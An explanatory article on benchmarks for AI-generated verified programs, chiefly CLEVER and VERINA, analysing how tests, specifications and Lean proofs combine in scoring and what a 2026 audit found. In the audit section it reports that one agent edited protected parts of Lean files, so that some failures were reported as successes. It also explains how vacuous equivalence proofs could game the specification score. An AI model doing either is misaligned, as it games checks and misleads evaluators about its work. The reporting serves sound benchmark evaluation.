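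The researchers ran these tests on the reference specifications of two benchmarks, using the example inputs and outputs that came with them. The tests flagged 13 of VERINA's 189 entries and 18 of CLEVER's 161. Sixteen of the flagged CLEVER entries had a postcondition that was too weak, one had a possibly incorrect specification, and one had a faulty reference program. CLEVER's creators acknowledged all 18.

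The whole search took less than a day on a laptop and used no language model. It found the 13 faults in VERINA in nine minutes, while an AI prover needed about eight hours to compare the benchmark's specifications with newly written ones. With the prover's help, the total rose to 16.

Testing specifications against examples also misses many errors. The test for wrong outputs assumes that each input has only one right answer, so a task with several needs a different test. A specification that is too strict in some unusual case will pass unless an example covers that case, and the researchers found three such errors in specifications their own system had generated and tested. Sosso, Arora and Spitters later found arguable errors in 80 of CLEVER's reference specifications (*Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, 2026), so passing these tests is only modest evidence that a specification is right.

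### What tests add once a proof exists

When a program with a proof fails a test, the specification can help to locate the fault. Suppose the input satisfies the precondition, and the program returns y where the test expects e. If the postcondition can run, it can be applied to both outputs:

- If it rejects y, the running program is not doing what the proof claims. The fault is somewhere the proof doesn't reach, such as the compiler, a library, a false axiom or the verifier.
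- If it accepts y and rejects e, the specification and the test disagree about the right answer, and at least one of them is wrong.
- If it accepts both, either the specification is too weak or the task has several right answers and the test allows only one.

The last-element function with the postcondition "the result is in the list" is an example of the third case, because both the returned 1 and the expected 5 are in the list [5, 3, 1]. Sorting VCG's 353 test failures this way would show how many came from weak specifications.

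A proof also changes which tests are worth writing. Testing CompCert's optimiser with more random inputs is unlikely to find many faults, but testing the code around a verified part often finds some. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for this purpose, which duplicates network messages, interrupts disk writes and makes system calls fail. It also disables parts of a program at random to check whether the verifier detects the change. The toolkit can detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found without testing the verified code.

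Some tests check the verifier itself, and these can be very simple. Running IronFleet's build script on a program that asserts `false` would have shown that the script reported success even for programs that should fail verification.

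## What happens to the success rate when proofs replace tests?

The success rate usually falls when proofs replace tests. In the CLEVER benchmark's original 2025 results, models wrote Lean programs that compiled and passed a few tests for 60.9% to 83.2% of the tasks, but proved their programs correct for only 0.6% to 8.7%. When they also had to write a matching specification, no model solved more than one of the 161 tasks.

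*Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found that newer agents do far better on the same tasks. The original figures are therefore out of date, but they clearly show how much a score depends on the criterion, because they give results for the same models under several criteria.

### How CLEVER scores a task

Thakur and colleagues adapted 161 of HumanEval's 164 problems to Lean. They left out the MD5 task and two problems that rely on Python values of any type, which Lean's stricter type system could not represent faithfully. They wrote each reference specification by hand, which took about 25 minutes, plus another 15 for review. The whole benchmark therefore took roughly 107 hours, whereas HumanEval's tests already existed.

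A model starts from the task description in ordinary language and has to complete four steps:

1. Write a specification in Lean.
2. Prove that it is equivalent to the reference specification.
3. Write a program in Lean.
4. Prove that the program meets the reference specification.

A task counts as solved only if all four succeed. The model writes its own specification without seeing the reference, but it has to see the reference for the proofs because both theorems refer to it.

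The last step uses the reference specification so that a mistake in the model's specification doesn't affect the verdict on its program. If the two specifications have been proved equivalent, the choice between them makes no difference, since a program that meets one also meets the other.

Write R for the reference, G for the generated specification and f for a program. The equivalence theorem is

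$$\forall f:\;\bigl(\forall x:\,R(f,x)\bigr)\Leftrightarrow\bigl(\forall x:\,G(f,x)\bigr).$$

In words, a program satisfies R on all inputs exactly when it satisfies G on all inputs. Comparing R and G one input at a time would be too strict, because a specification can relate a program's outputs on different inputs. An example in the benchmark's prompts specifies the absolute value partly by requiring f(−x) = f(x), and f(−x) + f(x) = 2x when x is not negative. A model would more naturally write "f(x) is x if x is at least 0, and −x otherwise", which involves only f(x) at each x. Only the absolute value satisfies either specification on all inputs, even though their conditions at a single input differ.

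The evaluation runs as follows:

```
start a 600-second clock
write a specification, retrying until it compiles
prove it equivalent to the reference, retrying until Lean accepts
if time has run out: fail
write a program, retrying until it compiles
prove the program correct, retrying until Lean accepts
if time has run out: fail
otherwise: succeed
```

Thakur and colleagues call the resulting score pass@k-seconds, with k = 600. Here k is a time limit, not the number of attempts as in the pass@k described earlier, so a fast model gets more attempts than a slow one. They chose this score to compare approaches that differ in size, speed and use of paid services. A program counted as "compiled" may have taken many attempts.

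The loop never goes back to an earlier step. If a specification compiles but doesn't match the task, the model spends its remaining time looking for an equivalence proof that doesn't exist. A wrong program that compiles wastes time in the same way. The rule has some justification, since a model that had seen the reference could copy it into a new specification. But a fresh attempt in which the model can't see the reference would avoid this.

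This loop can't have produced all the published figures. In it, a model writes a program only after the equivalence proof has succeeded, so the number of programs proved correct can't exceed the number of equivalences proved. Yet one setup proved 14 programs correct and only 2 equivalences. Thakur and colleagues must have measured the two halves separately, at least for those figures.

### Adding two integers

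The only task that any model solved end to end was problem 53, which asks for the sum of two integers. In a shortened form, the two specifications and the equivalence proof look like this:

```
def reference (f : Int → Int → Int) (x y : Int) : Prop :=
  f x y - x - y = 0

def generated (f : Int → Int → Int) (x y : Int) : Prop :=
  f x y = x + y

theorem equivalent (f : Int → Int → Int) :
    (∀ x y, reference f x y) ↔ (∀ x y, generated f x y) := by
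  constructor
  · intro h x y
    have hxy := h x y
    unfold reference at hxy
    unfold generated
    omega
  · intro h x y
    have hxy := h x y
    unfold generated at hxy
    unfold reference
    omega
```

Thakur and colleagues wrote the reference with subtraction so that it would not directly reveal the program. Proving each of the theorem's two directions takes one step of algebra, moving x and y to the other side of the equation. The tactic `omega`, which solves linear integer problems, does that step.

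The program and its correctness proof are shorter:

```
def addInts (x y : Int) : Int := x + y

theorem addInts_correct (x y : Int) : reference addInts x y := by
  unfold reference addInts
  omega
```

Even this task was hard for the models of the time. Without a proof-search tool, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 each proved only one equivalence in the whole benchmark, which must have been the one for problem 53, since both solved that problem. Their proofs were 38 and 26 lines long and took about three minutes to find. The mathematics is simple, so the difficulty was probably in writing Lean.

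HumanEval would run the program on a few examples. Thakur and colleagues list two for this task: 2 and 3 should give 5, and 5 and 7 should give 12. A program that returns 5x − 2y + 1 passes both tests, although it gives 1 instead of 0 for 0 and 0. To prove the program correct, a model would have to show that 4x − 3y + 1 = 0 for all integers x and y, which is false when both are 0.

### The original results

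Thakur and colleagues tested four models with one or two worked examples in the prompt, and tested two of them again with COPRA, an agent that searches for proofs. COPRA prompts the model for one tactic at a time and gives it what remains to be proved, along with any error message from Lean. COPRA is used only for the two proof steps, so the model writes the specification and the program as before.

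| Setup | Specification compiles | Equivalence proved | Program compiles and passes tests | Program proved correct | Solved end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 1 (0.6%) | 68.3% | 1 (0.6%) | 0 |
| o4-mini | 82.6% | 2 (1.2%) | 83.2% | 3 (1.9%) | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 | 87.0% | 1 (0.6%) | 65.2% | 3 (1.9%) | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4% | 1 (0.6%) | 60.9% | 9 (5.6%) | 1 |
| GPT-4o with COPRA | 76.4% | 3 (1.9%) | 68.3% | 6 (3.7%) | 1 |
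| Claude 3.7 with COPRA | 81.4% | 2 (1.2%) | 65.2% | 14 (8.7%) | 1 |

The two compilation columns measure different things. A specification compiles if Lean accepts it as well formed, even if it describes the wrong task. Thakur and colleagues also required programs to pass tests adapted from HumanEval's examples, so the program column is closer to an ordinary test-based score.

The best setup depends on the metric. On programs that compile and pass their tests, o4-mini leads with 83.2% and DeepSeek-R1 is last. On correctness proofs, Claude 3.7 with COPRA leads with 14, DeepSeek-R1 is second and o4-mini has 3. The main table of the benchmark's public ranking, *CLEVER Leaderboard*, sorts setups by tasks solved end to end and then by number of proofs, which puts the o4-mini result fifth (under the name "GPT-4o mini"). A second table sorts by compilation rate and puts it first.

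Part of the difference between the rankings comes from the proof tool. Claude 3.7's programs compiled and passed their tests at the same rate with and without COPRA, but the number it proved correct rose from 3 to 14 with the tool. Better code probably explains little of that increase. A proof acceptance rate depends on a system's ability both to write programs and to find proofs, so a low rate doesn't show which ability is weak.

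Claude 3.7 with COPRA also proved every program that any other setup proved, so its lead doesn't come from a lucky set of tasks. However, it is only five tasks ahead of DeepSeek-R1. The setups barely differ in the end-to-end column, where five of the six solved only one task, and it was the same one.

### Why so few tasks passed every step

Thakur and colleagues attribute the low end-to-end rate largely to what they call mismatch. Tasks with easy equivalence proofs often have hard correctness proofs, and vice versa, so models rarely completed both for the same task. GPT-4o without COPRA seems to be an example. It proved one equivalence and one program correct but solved no task.

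Mismatch can explain only a small part of the result. The main obstacle was that the models could prove almost no equivalences. No setup proved more than three, so even if each of those tasks had also had a correctness proof, the best end-to-end score would have been 3 out of 161. Claude 3.7 with COPRA proved two equivalences, and one of those tasks already counts as solved, so without mismatch it would have solved at most one more.

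It is less clear why these proofs were so difficult. They were longer than the correctness proofs, averaging 16 to 38 lines depending on the setup, compared with 6 to 14. Thakur and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.7 with COPRA may have needed more than the 600 seconds allowed to find such long proofs. The successful equivalence proofs took only 87 to 309 seconds on average, but the failed tasks may have needed much longer. Some of the generated specifications may also have been wrong, in which case more time would not have helped.

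Correctness proofs pose a particular difficulty because they tend to follow the structure of the program. The proof usually has to treat each branch separately, and a recursive program needs an argument about every recursive call. Tactics that finish many mathematical exercises in one line often can't complete these proofs without help.

### Dropping tests, replacing them and requiring both

Thakur and colleagues leave tests out of CLEVER's main success metric because a test suite covers only some inputs. This is a good reason to require a proof even when the tests pass, but a weaker reason to ignore a failed test.

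It is easy to blame CLEVER's low scores on the decision to exclude tests, but removing a requirement can't lower a score. The scores fell because the benchmark added proofs. Three different changes to a success criterion are involved here:

- *Dropping tests* changes "passes the tests and has a proof" to "has a proof".
- *Replacing tests* changes "passes the tests" to "has a proof".
- *Adding proofs* changes "passes the tests" to "passes the tests and has a proof".

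To compare them, take a fixed collection of submissions, one for each task, and consider only the program and its correctness proof. Let T be the set of submissions whose program passes the tests, P the set with an accepted proof, and C the set whose program is correct. If the tests are right, every correct program passes them, so C is contained in T. If every reference specification is complete, no wrong program can have a valid proof, so P is contained in C. Together,

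$$P\subseteq C\subseteq T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P\cap T=P\quad\text{and}\quad |P|\le|T|.$$

The first equation means that dropping the tests changes nothing once proofs are required, because every program with a proof also passes the tests. The second means that replacing tests with proofs can lower the success rate but can't raise it. Adding proofs to the tests has the same effect as replacing the tests with proofs, since both leave the set P.

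Claude 3.7 with COPRA had 105 programs that compiled and passed their tests, and 14 with a correctness proof. If all 14 are among the 105, the score when both tests and proofs are required is also 14.

The argument needs complete specifications but not sound ones. An unsound specification rejects some correct programs, so P shrinks but stays inside T. Soundness still affects how far the score falls. If a specification rejects every correct program, a model can't succeed on that task.

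Without these assumptions, less follows:

| Change | With any specifications and tests | With complete specifications and right tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping tests | The rate can't fall | The rate stays the same |
| Replacing tests with proofs | The rate can rise or fall | The rate can't rise |
| Adding proofs to tests | The rate can't rise | The rate can't rise, and equals the rate for proofs alone |

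Dropping a task's tests makes no difference if the specification already forces the expected output on each tested input. This condition is weaker than completeness, and we can check it for a single task. For problem 53, the reference specification requires f(2, 3) − 2 − 3 = 0, so f(2, 3) must be 5. Likewise, f(5, 7) must be 12, so any program that meets the specification passes both tests.

Some of the 91 programs behind the fall from 105 to 14 were probably wrong, but others may have been correct programs that the model couldn't prove. For some tasks, it may have had no chance of finding a proof. One CLEVER problem asks for the nth prime number in the Fibonacci sequence, and a simple search gives the expected answers 2, 3, 5, 13 and 89. To prove that the search finishes for every n, a model would have to prove that there are infinitely many prime Fibonacci numbers, which is an open question.

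### Tests in the search for a program

The set argument depends on the submissions staying the same when the criterion changes. But tests also affect which program a model submits, including in CLEVER. Thakur and colleagues describe the benchmark in their abstract as avoiding "test-case supervision", but the prompt for writing a program can include test cases and tells the model that its code should pass them.

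Tests also affect the retry loop if a program has to pass them before it counts as compiled. Suppose a model's first program for problem 53 returns x − y. The program fails a test with inputs 2 and 3, so the model can try again. Without tests, the loop accepts the program because it type-checks, and the model spends the rest of its 600 seconds trying to prove something false.

Removing tests from the loop could therefore lower the number of proved programs, even though removing them from the final criterion can't. Using tests in the loop doesn't weaken the guarantee, since the model still has to prove its program correct.

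### When a specification or a test is wrong

A faulty reference specification can break the inclusion. Thakur and colleagues specify the area of a triangle with side a and height h roughly as follows:

```
a = 0 → result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 * result / a = h)
```

The specification is meant to require that the result is 0 if a is 0, and that twice the result divided by a equals h otherwise. But in Lean, `∧` ("and") binds more tightly than `→` ("implies"), so everything after the first arrow applies only when a is 0, and the specification requires nothing for any other side length.

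A program that always returns 0 meets this specification but fails one of the task's own tests, in which a side of 5 and a height of 3 should give 7.5. If a model submitted this program with a proof, it would count as a success under a metric that requires only the proof, but not under one that requires both passing tests and a proof. Dropping tests or replacing them with proofs would then raise the score by counting a wrong program as correct.

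Another reference has the opposite fault. The task is to compute the remainder when 2^n is divided by p, which makes sense only if p is greater than 0. The specification lists "p is greater than 0" as a condition on the output, when it should be a precondition. The correctness theorem also covers p = 0, where no output can meet that condition, so no program can be proved correct. A correct program still passes the tests, for example by returning 3 for n = 3 and p = 5. The task is therefore impossible under any metric that requires a proof, whether or not it also requires passing the tests.

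Tests can be wrong too. One task asks for a program that removes the vowels from a piece of text, but its Lean tests belong to a different task, which extends text into a palindrome. They expect "cat" to become "catac", while a correct program returns "ct". The tests for two other tasks don't compile because they put longer text in single quotes, which Lean allows only for single characters. If a benchmark requires both tests and proofs, such errors can make a correct program with a valid proof fail, and dropping the tests would then correctly raise the score.

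A higher score after dropping tests can therefore mean either that weak specifications accepted incorrect programs or that faulty tests no longer reject correct ones. The two scores alone don't show which has happened, so someone has to inspect the programs that have a proof but fail a test.

### Do failed tests still block success in CLEVER?

Tests probably still count toward end-to-end success, despite the stated decision to exclude them. According to Thakur and colleagues, an implementation counts as compiled only if it also passes its tests, and a task counts as solved end to end only if its implementation compiles, so solving a task requires passing its tests. The *CLEVER Leaderboard*, however, defines "compiled" as syntactically valid and type-checked, without mentioning tests.

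The behavior of the scoring software matters more than either definition. Thakur and colleagues' evaluation package compiles each submission with Lean and reports whether the implementation compiled and whether Lean accepted the proofs, according to its documentation. The tests are written as Lean commands, so an error in one can stop the whole file from compiling. But in the published data, the tests for many tasks, including problem 53, are commented out, so Lean ignores them unless the software turns them back into commands.

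The most direct evidence comes from Sosso and colleagues, who compared Claude's own reports of success with the scoring software's verdicts. The reports and verdicts differed in only two cases. In one, the software rejected an otherwise correct solution because a bug in the test cases made compilation fail. This shows that a test alone could block a solution, but it is a single case from a modified copy of the benchmark, so it doesn't prove that the original software ran every test.

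If the original evaluation worked the same way, CLEVER in practice required both tests and proofs. That can't have changed the 2025 results much, because each setup had at most three equivalence proofs, so tests could have blocked at most three otherwise complete solutions per setup. Faulty tests matter more for newer agents, which can prove most of the programs they write. Sosso and colleagues corrected the faulty tests they found in their copy of the benchmark.

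## Does a low end-to-end rate reflect the models or the benchmark?

CLEVER's low end-to-end rate mostly reflected the limits of 2025 models, but for newer agents it is mostly due to flaws in the benchmark. In 2026, Sosso and colleagues audited CLEVER and found problems in 95 of its 161 tasks. Of the other 66, the best 2025 setups solved only one, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 59.

### From one task to 59

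The audit ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and Kimi K2.5 in OpenHands. Each agent worked through all 161 tasks, with one attempt at writing the specification under each of two prompts. Under CLEVER's original criterion, GPT-5.4 solved 56 tasks, Claude 55 and Kimi 35. A third run raised Claude's total to 59. In that run, Claude wrote up to four specifications for each of 105 tasks where its previous specification had not matched the reference.

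Better models are only one reason for the rise from 1 to 59, because other things changed too:

- The agents could compile their work as they went, search Lean's libraries for useful theorems and consult a package of advice on Lean proofs.
- Each step had a limit of one hour (four for Kimi, which ran on a slower local cluster). The original limit was ten minutes for the whole task.
- Several specifications per task could count. The second prompt also gave advice based on the style of the reference specifications.
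- The auditors corrected faulty tests and typing errors in the benchmark's files, though they left the reference specifications alone.

The results don't show how much each change contributed, but the extra time probably mattered. Claude's median proof attempt took 6.7 minutes and each task needs two proofs, so a typical task would have run past the original limit.

In early runs, Kimi often edited parts of the Lean file that it was not allowed to change, for example by adding an assumption to the theorem. Some of these edits caused failures to be reported as successes. Sosso and colleagues added a check that restored the original text and told the agent to continue.

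### How the auditors found faulty tasks

When an agent couldn't prove its specification equivalent to the reference, it had to report either that it hadn't found a proof or that no proof could exist. If it reported that no proof could exist, it also had to explain whether its own specification was wrong, the reference was wrong, or both were defensible readings of the description. It had to support these claims with a rigorous argument or a counterexample.

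The final list of faults comes from Claude's reports. Sosso and colleagues inspected these by hand, settled cases where Claude's runs disagreed and added one fault that the reports had missed. CLEVER's authors then reviewed the verdicts on their benchmark and accepted them. The list contains:

- 80 tasks with an arguably flawed reference specification;
- 13 tasks with a sound reference but a second defensible reading, which Claude's specifications followed instead;
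- 4 tasks that are infeasible because of parts of the benchmark that a model can't change.

The total is 95 because two tasks appear in two of these groups. An earlier search, which tested the specifications on generated wrong outputs, had flagged only 18 tasks.

GPT-5.4 and Kimi did not influence the list, and between them they reported a flaw in 77 of the 81 tasks with a flawed reference or helper definition. They also reported flaws in eight tasks where the auditors found none. This agreement would be weak evidence on its own, because all three agents had the same prompts, which listed "the reference is wrong" as a possible answer. The counterexamples are better evidence because a person can check them without trusting any model.

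Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation. CLEVER was public before these models came out, but a model that had memorised the reference specifications would tend to reproduce their errors rather than flag them. The auditors also gave a random sample of 16 tasks to GPT-5.1, whose training data ends before CLEVER's release. It reported flaws in seven of the nine faulty references in the sample and in none of the other seven tasks.

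Thakur and colleagues had described their hand-written specifications as complete and free of loopholes. The palindrome specification they print as an example of good style is one of the 80.

### "And" where "implies" was meant

Of the 80 flawed references, 48 contain a mistake in expressing the requirement in Lean. The most common mistake, found in 15 tasks, is confusion between a condition on the input and a requirement on the output.

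Problem 50 asks for a program that shifts every letter five places along the alphabet, so that "abc" becomes "fgh". In a shortened form, its specification in Thakur and colleagues' data reads:

```
isAlphabetic s ∧ isShifted s result
```

The left half requires the input `s` to contain only letters. The symbol `∧` ("and") turns this precondition into a requirement, as in the earlier remainder task. The text "a b" contains a space, so the left half is false and no program can satisfy the specification.

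Replacing "and" with "implies" repairs this:

```
isAlphabetic s → isShifted s result
```

An implication is true whenever its left half is false, so the program may now return anything for "a b". It must still return "fgh" for "abc".

Problem 24 has the opposite mistake. The task is to find the largest number below n that divides n evenly, which is 5 when n is 15. The reference specification is:

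```
0 < n → 0 < result → result ∣ n →
  ∀ x, x ∣ n → x ≠ n → x ≤ result
```

Only `0 < n` should be a precondition. The next two conditions, that the result is positive and divides n, are requirements on the program, but the arrows turn them into assumptions. A program that always returns 0 makes the assumption `0 < result` false, so it meets the specification for every n.

The same confusion can therefore make a specification impossible to satisfy or far too easy. Another 12 tasks have missing brackets, as in the triangle specification described earlier. Four go wrong because subtraction or division of natural numbers in Lean discards part of the answer, so 3 − 5 is 0. In one of these, the reference treats every negative score as 0 when comparing scores.

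The specification states the wrong requirement in 34 tasks, some of which also have an encoding mistake. The reference for one encryption task shifts letters in the wrong direction, so it describes decryption. Another reference specifies the smallest prime number in a list, but the task requires the largest.

Claude's specifications had almost none of these encoding mistakes. When they were wrong, Claude had usually left out or misunderstood a requirement. Specifications written by people and by models may therefore need different checks.

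### Tasks with two readings or no solution

In Problem 29, the program must return the words in a list that start with a given prefix. The reference specification accepts the right words in any order, while Claude's requires their original order. For the list ["abc", "bcd", "array"] and the prefix "a", the reference accepts both ["abc", "array"] and ["array", "abc"], but Claude's specification accepts only the first. Both readings of the problem are defensible, but the specifications aren't equivalent, so CLEVER counts the task as a failure.

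In Claude's first run, 22 specifications differed from the reference in this way, and 15 of them were strictly stronger. Any program that meets one of these 15 also meets the reference, so a user would lose nothing by having a proof against Claude's version. CLEVER still gives no credit because it requires a proof that each specification implies the other.

Asking Claude to cover more readings hardly helped. In the third run, it wrote 290 specifications for the 105 unmatched tasks, but only 15 of these specifications, covering 11 tasks, had an equivalence proof. Most of the unmatched tasks had a flawed reference, so even a complete list of sensible readings would not have included a match for them.

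Two of the infeasible tasks depend on open mathematical questions. One is the problem on prime Fibonacci numbers mentioned earlier. The other concerns the Collatz sequence, which halves each even number and replaces each odd number n with 3n + 1. A correctness proof would have to settle the conjecture that this sequence always reaches 1. In a third task, which evaluates arithmetic expressions, a supplied helper function returns no value for division by zero, so no program can satisfy the specification.

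The fourth, problem 32, looks difficult but not impossible. The task is to find a root of an odd-degree polynomial, a value of x at which it equals zero, and CLEVER requires the answer to be a fraction. The polynomial x³ + 2 has no such root. Claude's specifications all required an exact root, so no program could meet them. The reference only requires the polynomial's value to be within a millionth of zero, which some fraction always satisfies. Writing a program that finds one is still hard. CLEVER's own solution uses Newton's method, which can fail even on simple polynomials. On x³ − 2x + 2, starting from 1, it alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

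### Valid and accepted specifications

Sosso and colleagues call a generated specification *accepted* if Lean accepts a proof that it is equivalent to the reference, and *valid* if it expresses a defensible reading of the task description, whether or not it matches the reference.

They also ran a version of the benchmark in which each agent proved its programs correct against its own specifications. Excluding the four infeasible tasks leaves 157. Claude's success rate on its own specifications depends heavily on what else they have to satisfy:

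| What counts as success | Claude's result |
|---|---|
| A program proved against Claude's own specification | 154 of 157 (98.1%) |
| The same, with a valid specification | 151 of 157 (96.2%) |
| The same, with an accepted specification | 60 of 157 (38.2%) |
| CLEVER's criterion: an accepted specification and a program proved against the reference | 59 of 161 (36.6%) |

The drop from 151 to 60 comes entirely from the equivalence proof requirement. On the other 91 tasks, Claude had a program, a proof and a specification that the auditors considered reasonable. In most of these cases, the reference was flawed or was based on a different reading of the task, so no equivalence proof could exist.

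The last two rows are close because an equivalence proof carries a correctness proof over from one specification to the other. They differ slightly because they come from different runs.

An earlier version of the paper by Sosso and colleagues reported an end-to-end success rate of 98.1%, but it would have counted a program that matched a wrong specification as a success. Requiring a valid specification makes a small difference for Claude and a larger one for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 proved programs correct for 153 of the 157 tasks, but only 142 of those 153 had a valid specification.

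The 151 figure is less certain than the 60 because Lean can't check validity, so it rests on the agents' judgement and the auditors' inspection. The CLEVER team's review covered the faults in the benchmark, not whether Claude's specifications were right. Some of those specifications had mistakes that became apparent only when Claude tried to prove a program correct, so other mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

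Outsiders can't easily repeat the inspection either. The auditors published only cryptographic fingerprints of the generated specifications, to keep solutions out of future training data. They provide the full files on request.

### Equivalence between impossible specifications

CLEVER's equivalence theorem has a fault that would remain even if the task descriptions were perfectly clear. The theorem is that a program satisfies the reference R on all inputs exactly when it satisfies the generated specification G on all inputs.

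Suppose that no program satisfies R on every input. Then the first half of this claim is false for every program. If no program satisfies G on every input either, the second half is also false for every program. Two false statements are logically equivalent, so the theorem is true, even if R and G describe completely different tasks. The proof in Lean takes one line:

```
theorem vacuous (R G : (Nat → Nat) → Nat → Prop)
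    (hR : ∀ f, ¬ ∀ x, R f x)
    (hG : ∀ f, ¬ ∀ x, G f x) :
    ∀ f, (∀ x, R f x) ↔ (∀ x, G f x) :=
  fun f => iff_of_false (hR f) (hG f)
```

A model can prove two specifications equivalent if each has an input for which no output is valid, even if the inputs differ. For problem 50, a model could submit the specification `False` and prove it equivalent to the reference by showing that no output satisfies the reference on "a b".

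Claude proved two such *vacuous* equivalences during the audit. One was for problem 67, where the program is given text such as "5 apples and 6 oranges" and the total number of fruits, and must return the number of mangoes. The reference specification requires the text to have this form but has no precondition that excludes other text, so no answer can satisfy it on the input "hello". Claude's specification was also impossible to satisfy on some input, so the equivalence proof succeeded.

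A vacuous equivalence can raise the score for specifications but not CLEVER's end-to-end score, because end-to-end success also requires a program that meets the reference specification, and in these cases no such program exists.

### Proofs against flawed references

Correctness proofs have a more serious problem. About a third of each agent's accepted proofs showed that a program was correct against a flawed reference. This was true for 34 of the 104 tasks with accepted proofs from Claude, 33 of 105 from GPT-5.4 and 24 of 77 from Kimi.

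These programs may still be correct. A program that finds the largest divisor correctly also meets the weak specification for problem 24, but a proof that a program meets this specification is little evidence that it finds the largest divisor. If a specification describes decryption when the task asks for encryption, though, any program that meets it is wrong. The agents could see the reference while writing their programs, so they could follow its mistakes.

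Weak specifications were easier to satisfy. The auditors classified 17 tasks as having a type of flaw that weakens the specification, and Claude had a correctness proof for 13 of them. It had one for only 21 of the other 64 flawed tasks.

Requiring an equivalence proof kept almost all of these cases out of the end-to-end score. An agent that understands the task will write a specification that differs from a flawed reference, so it can't prove the two equivalent. Only one of the end-to-end successes, by GPT-5.4, was on a task with a flawed reference. The few equivalence proofs that Lean accepted on such tasks were vacuous or used a generated specification with the same mistake as the reference.

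### What the strict criterion gained and lost

Across its three specification runs on CLEVER, Claude had a valid specification and a program proved correct against the reference specification for 102 tasks. Also requiring a proof that the two specifications were equivalent reduced this to 59. Of the 43 tasks removed, 34 had a flawed reference, so their correctness proofs were poor evidence that the programs were correct. The other nine had a sound reference, and CLEVER rejected apparently good work.

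That is a reasonable tradeoff for people who want to avoid false successes. The equivalence step was also much better at finding errors. Claude blamed the reference in 79 tasks when it compared specifications in its first two runs, but in only 44 when it tried to prove programs correct.

Errors in the reference specifications caused the larger loss. When Claude worked from its own specifications, it had a valid specification and a proved program for 151 tasks, but CLEVER's criterion credits it with 59. Strict comparison with correct references would have rejected far fewer of the 151.

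The defects can't explain the 2025 scores. Removing all 95 affected tasks would raise the best result only from 1 in 161 (0.6%) to 1 in 66 (1.5%), but it would raise Claude's from 37% to 89%. The 89% is somewhat too high, because the list of affected tasks depends partly on where Claude failed. A task was classed as having two readings only if Claude never matched the reference, and references that Claude did match received less scrutiny.

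### What the auditors recommend

Sosso and colleagues recommend checking specifications while people are still writing them, using generated tests and an agent that looks for mistakes. Their list of error types can serve as a checklist. They expect such checks to catch mistakes like the encoding errors in the 48 references. The cost seems modest. The median proof attempt by Claude cost $1.17, whereas people took about 40 minutes to write and review each CLEVER specification.

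They also want the model and the benchmark's authors to interpret the task the same way. A description can state whether order matters or fix the types of the inputs and outputs. A language model can look for other readings, and the authors can revise the description until only one remains. This would make equivalence a fairer test, but it would also remove some of the difficulty of interpreting ambiguous requests, which is part of writing a specification in practice.

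The auditors suggest preventing vacuous equivalences by comparing the specifications separately at each input, or by requiring a program with a correctness proof for each specification. Comparing them separately would wrongly reject some good specifications, such as the earlier absolute-value example. Requiring a program avoids wrongly rejecting these and would expose any reference specification that no program can satisfy. CLEVER includes its own Lean programs for 43 tasks but complete correctness proofs for only four.

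One of those four proofs is for the faulty palindrome specification, so proving a program correct doesn't show that its specification is complete. When an equivalence proof isn't practical, Sosso and colleagues recommend combining generated tests of the specification with agents that judge it. They also recommend asking the model to prove a program correct against its own specification, which can reveal contradictions.

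They recommend harder tasks, such as programs with several functions or whole software projects, only after these repairs. On the 78 CLEVER tasks with sound references and no infeasible parts, Claude proved 70 programs correct and GPT-5.4 proved 72, so the benchmark can no longer separate the two models.

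## How do other benchmarks combine tests, specifications and proofs?

Several other benchmarks ask models for specifications, code and proofs, but they differ in which of these must succeed together. VERINA (Ye and colleagues) scores each one separately and also reports a combined rate. VeriContest (Xie and colleagues) requires all three to pass on the same task. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports test results as a second measure but counts a program as solved if Dafny accepts it. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) multiplies several partial scores into a single number between 0 and 1.

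The table shows the best result from each of these papers. It also includes two results for WybeCoder, the system by Gloeckle and colleagues that writes imperative programs in Lean.

| Benchmark | The model writes | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Specification, code, proof | Specification agrees with the reference, code passes tests, proof is against the reference | 3.2% (o3 and o4-mini, 2025) |
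| VeriContest | Specification, code, proof | Specification passes its checks, code passes tests, proof is against the model's own specification | 6.76% (GPT-5.5, spring 2026) |
| LCB-Pro-Dafny | Code, proof | Proof is against a supplied specification | 56.4% (AxDafny, mid-2026) |
| VeriBench | Theorems, code, proofs | No pass mark, only a composite score | 0.29 out of 1 (Codex with GPT-5.4, mid-2026) |
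| VERINA, with WybeCoder | Code, proof | Proof is against a supplied specification, or shows that no program can meet it | 74.1% (Claude Opus 4.5, April 2026) |
| CLEVER translated for WybeCoder | Code, proof | Proof is against a supplied specification | 62.1% (Claude Opus 4.5, April 2026) |

Ranking these results against each other makes little sense because the tasks differ, and a model that receives a specification has much less to do.

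### Separate scores for each stage

VERINA has 189 Lean tasks. Ye and colleagues translated 108 from two collections of Dafny problems and adapted the other 81 from students' coursework. Each task has a description, a reference specification, a reference program and tests. The median task has five positive tests, which pair an input with a correct output, and twelve negative tests, in which the input violates the precondition or the output is wrong.

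A program counts as correct if it passes the positive tests. To measure proofs, the benchmark gives the model the reference specification and program, and Lean checks the model's proof.

Specifications take more work to score. The evaluation software first uses a language-model prover to try to prove that the generated and reference conditions are equivalent. If the prover fails, the software checks the generated conditions against the tests. For example, one task is to remove the element at position k from an array, and the reference precondition is that k is less than the array's length. If a model requires k to be less than the length minus 1, the positive test with k = 4 on a five-element array shows that the precondition excludes a valid input. If the model allows any k below the length plus 1, the negative test with k = 5 on the same array shows that the precondition is too permissive.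 Because a specification can pass on tests alone, the score mixes proofs with weaker evidence.

OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 72.6% for code, 52.3% for specifications and 4.9% for proofs with one attempt at each. It wrote both a correct program and a correct specification for 41.2% of tasks. This is close to the 38% expected if the two successes were unrelated, so the stages mostly failed independently. Requiring a proof as well cut the rate to 3.2%. As in CLEVER, the proof has to refer to the reference specification, so a model can't make its proof trivial by writing a specification that repeats its code.

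### What do the later VERINA scores count?

In December 2025 the company Harmonic announced a score of 96.8% on VERINA for its prover, Aristotle. *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) breaks this down into 160 proofs and 23 disproofs. In the disproofs, Aristotle showed that the benchmark's own program does not meet its specification.

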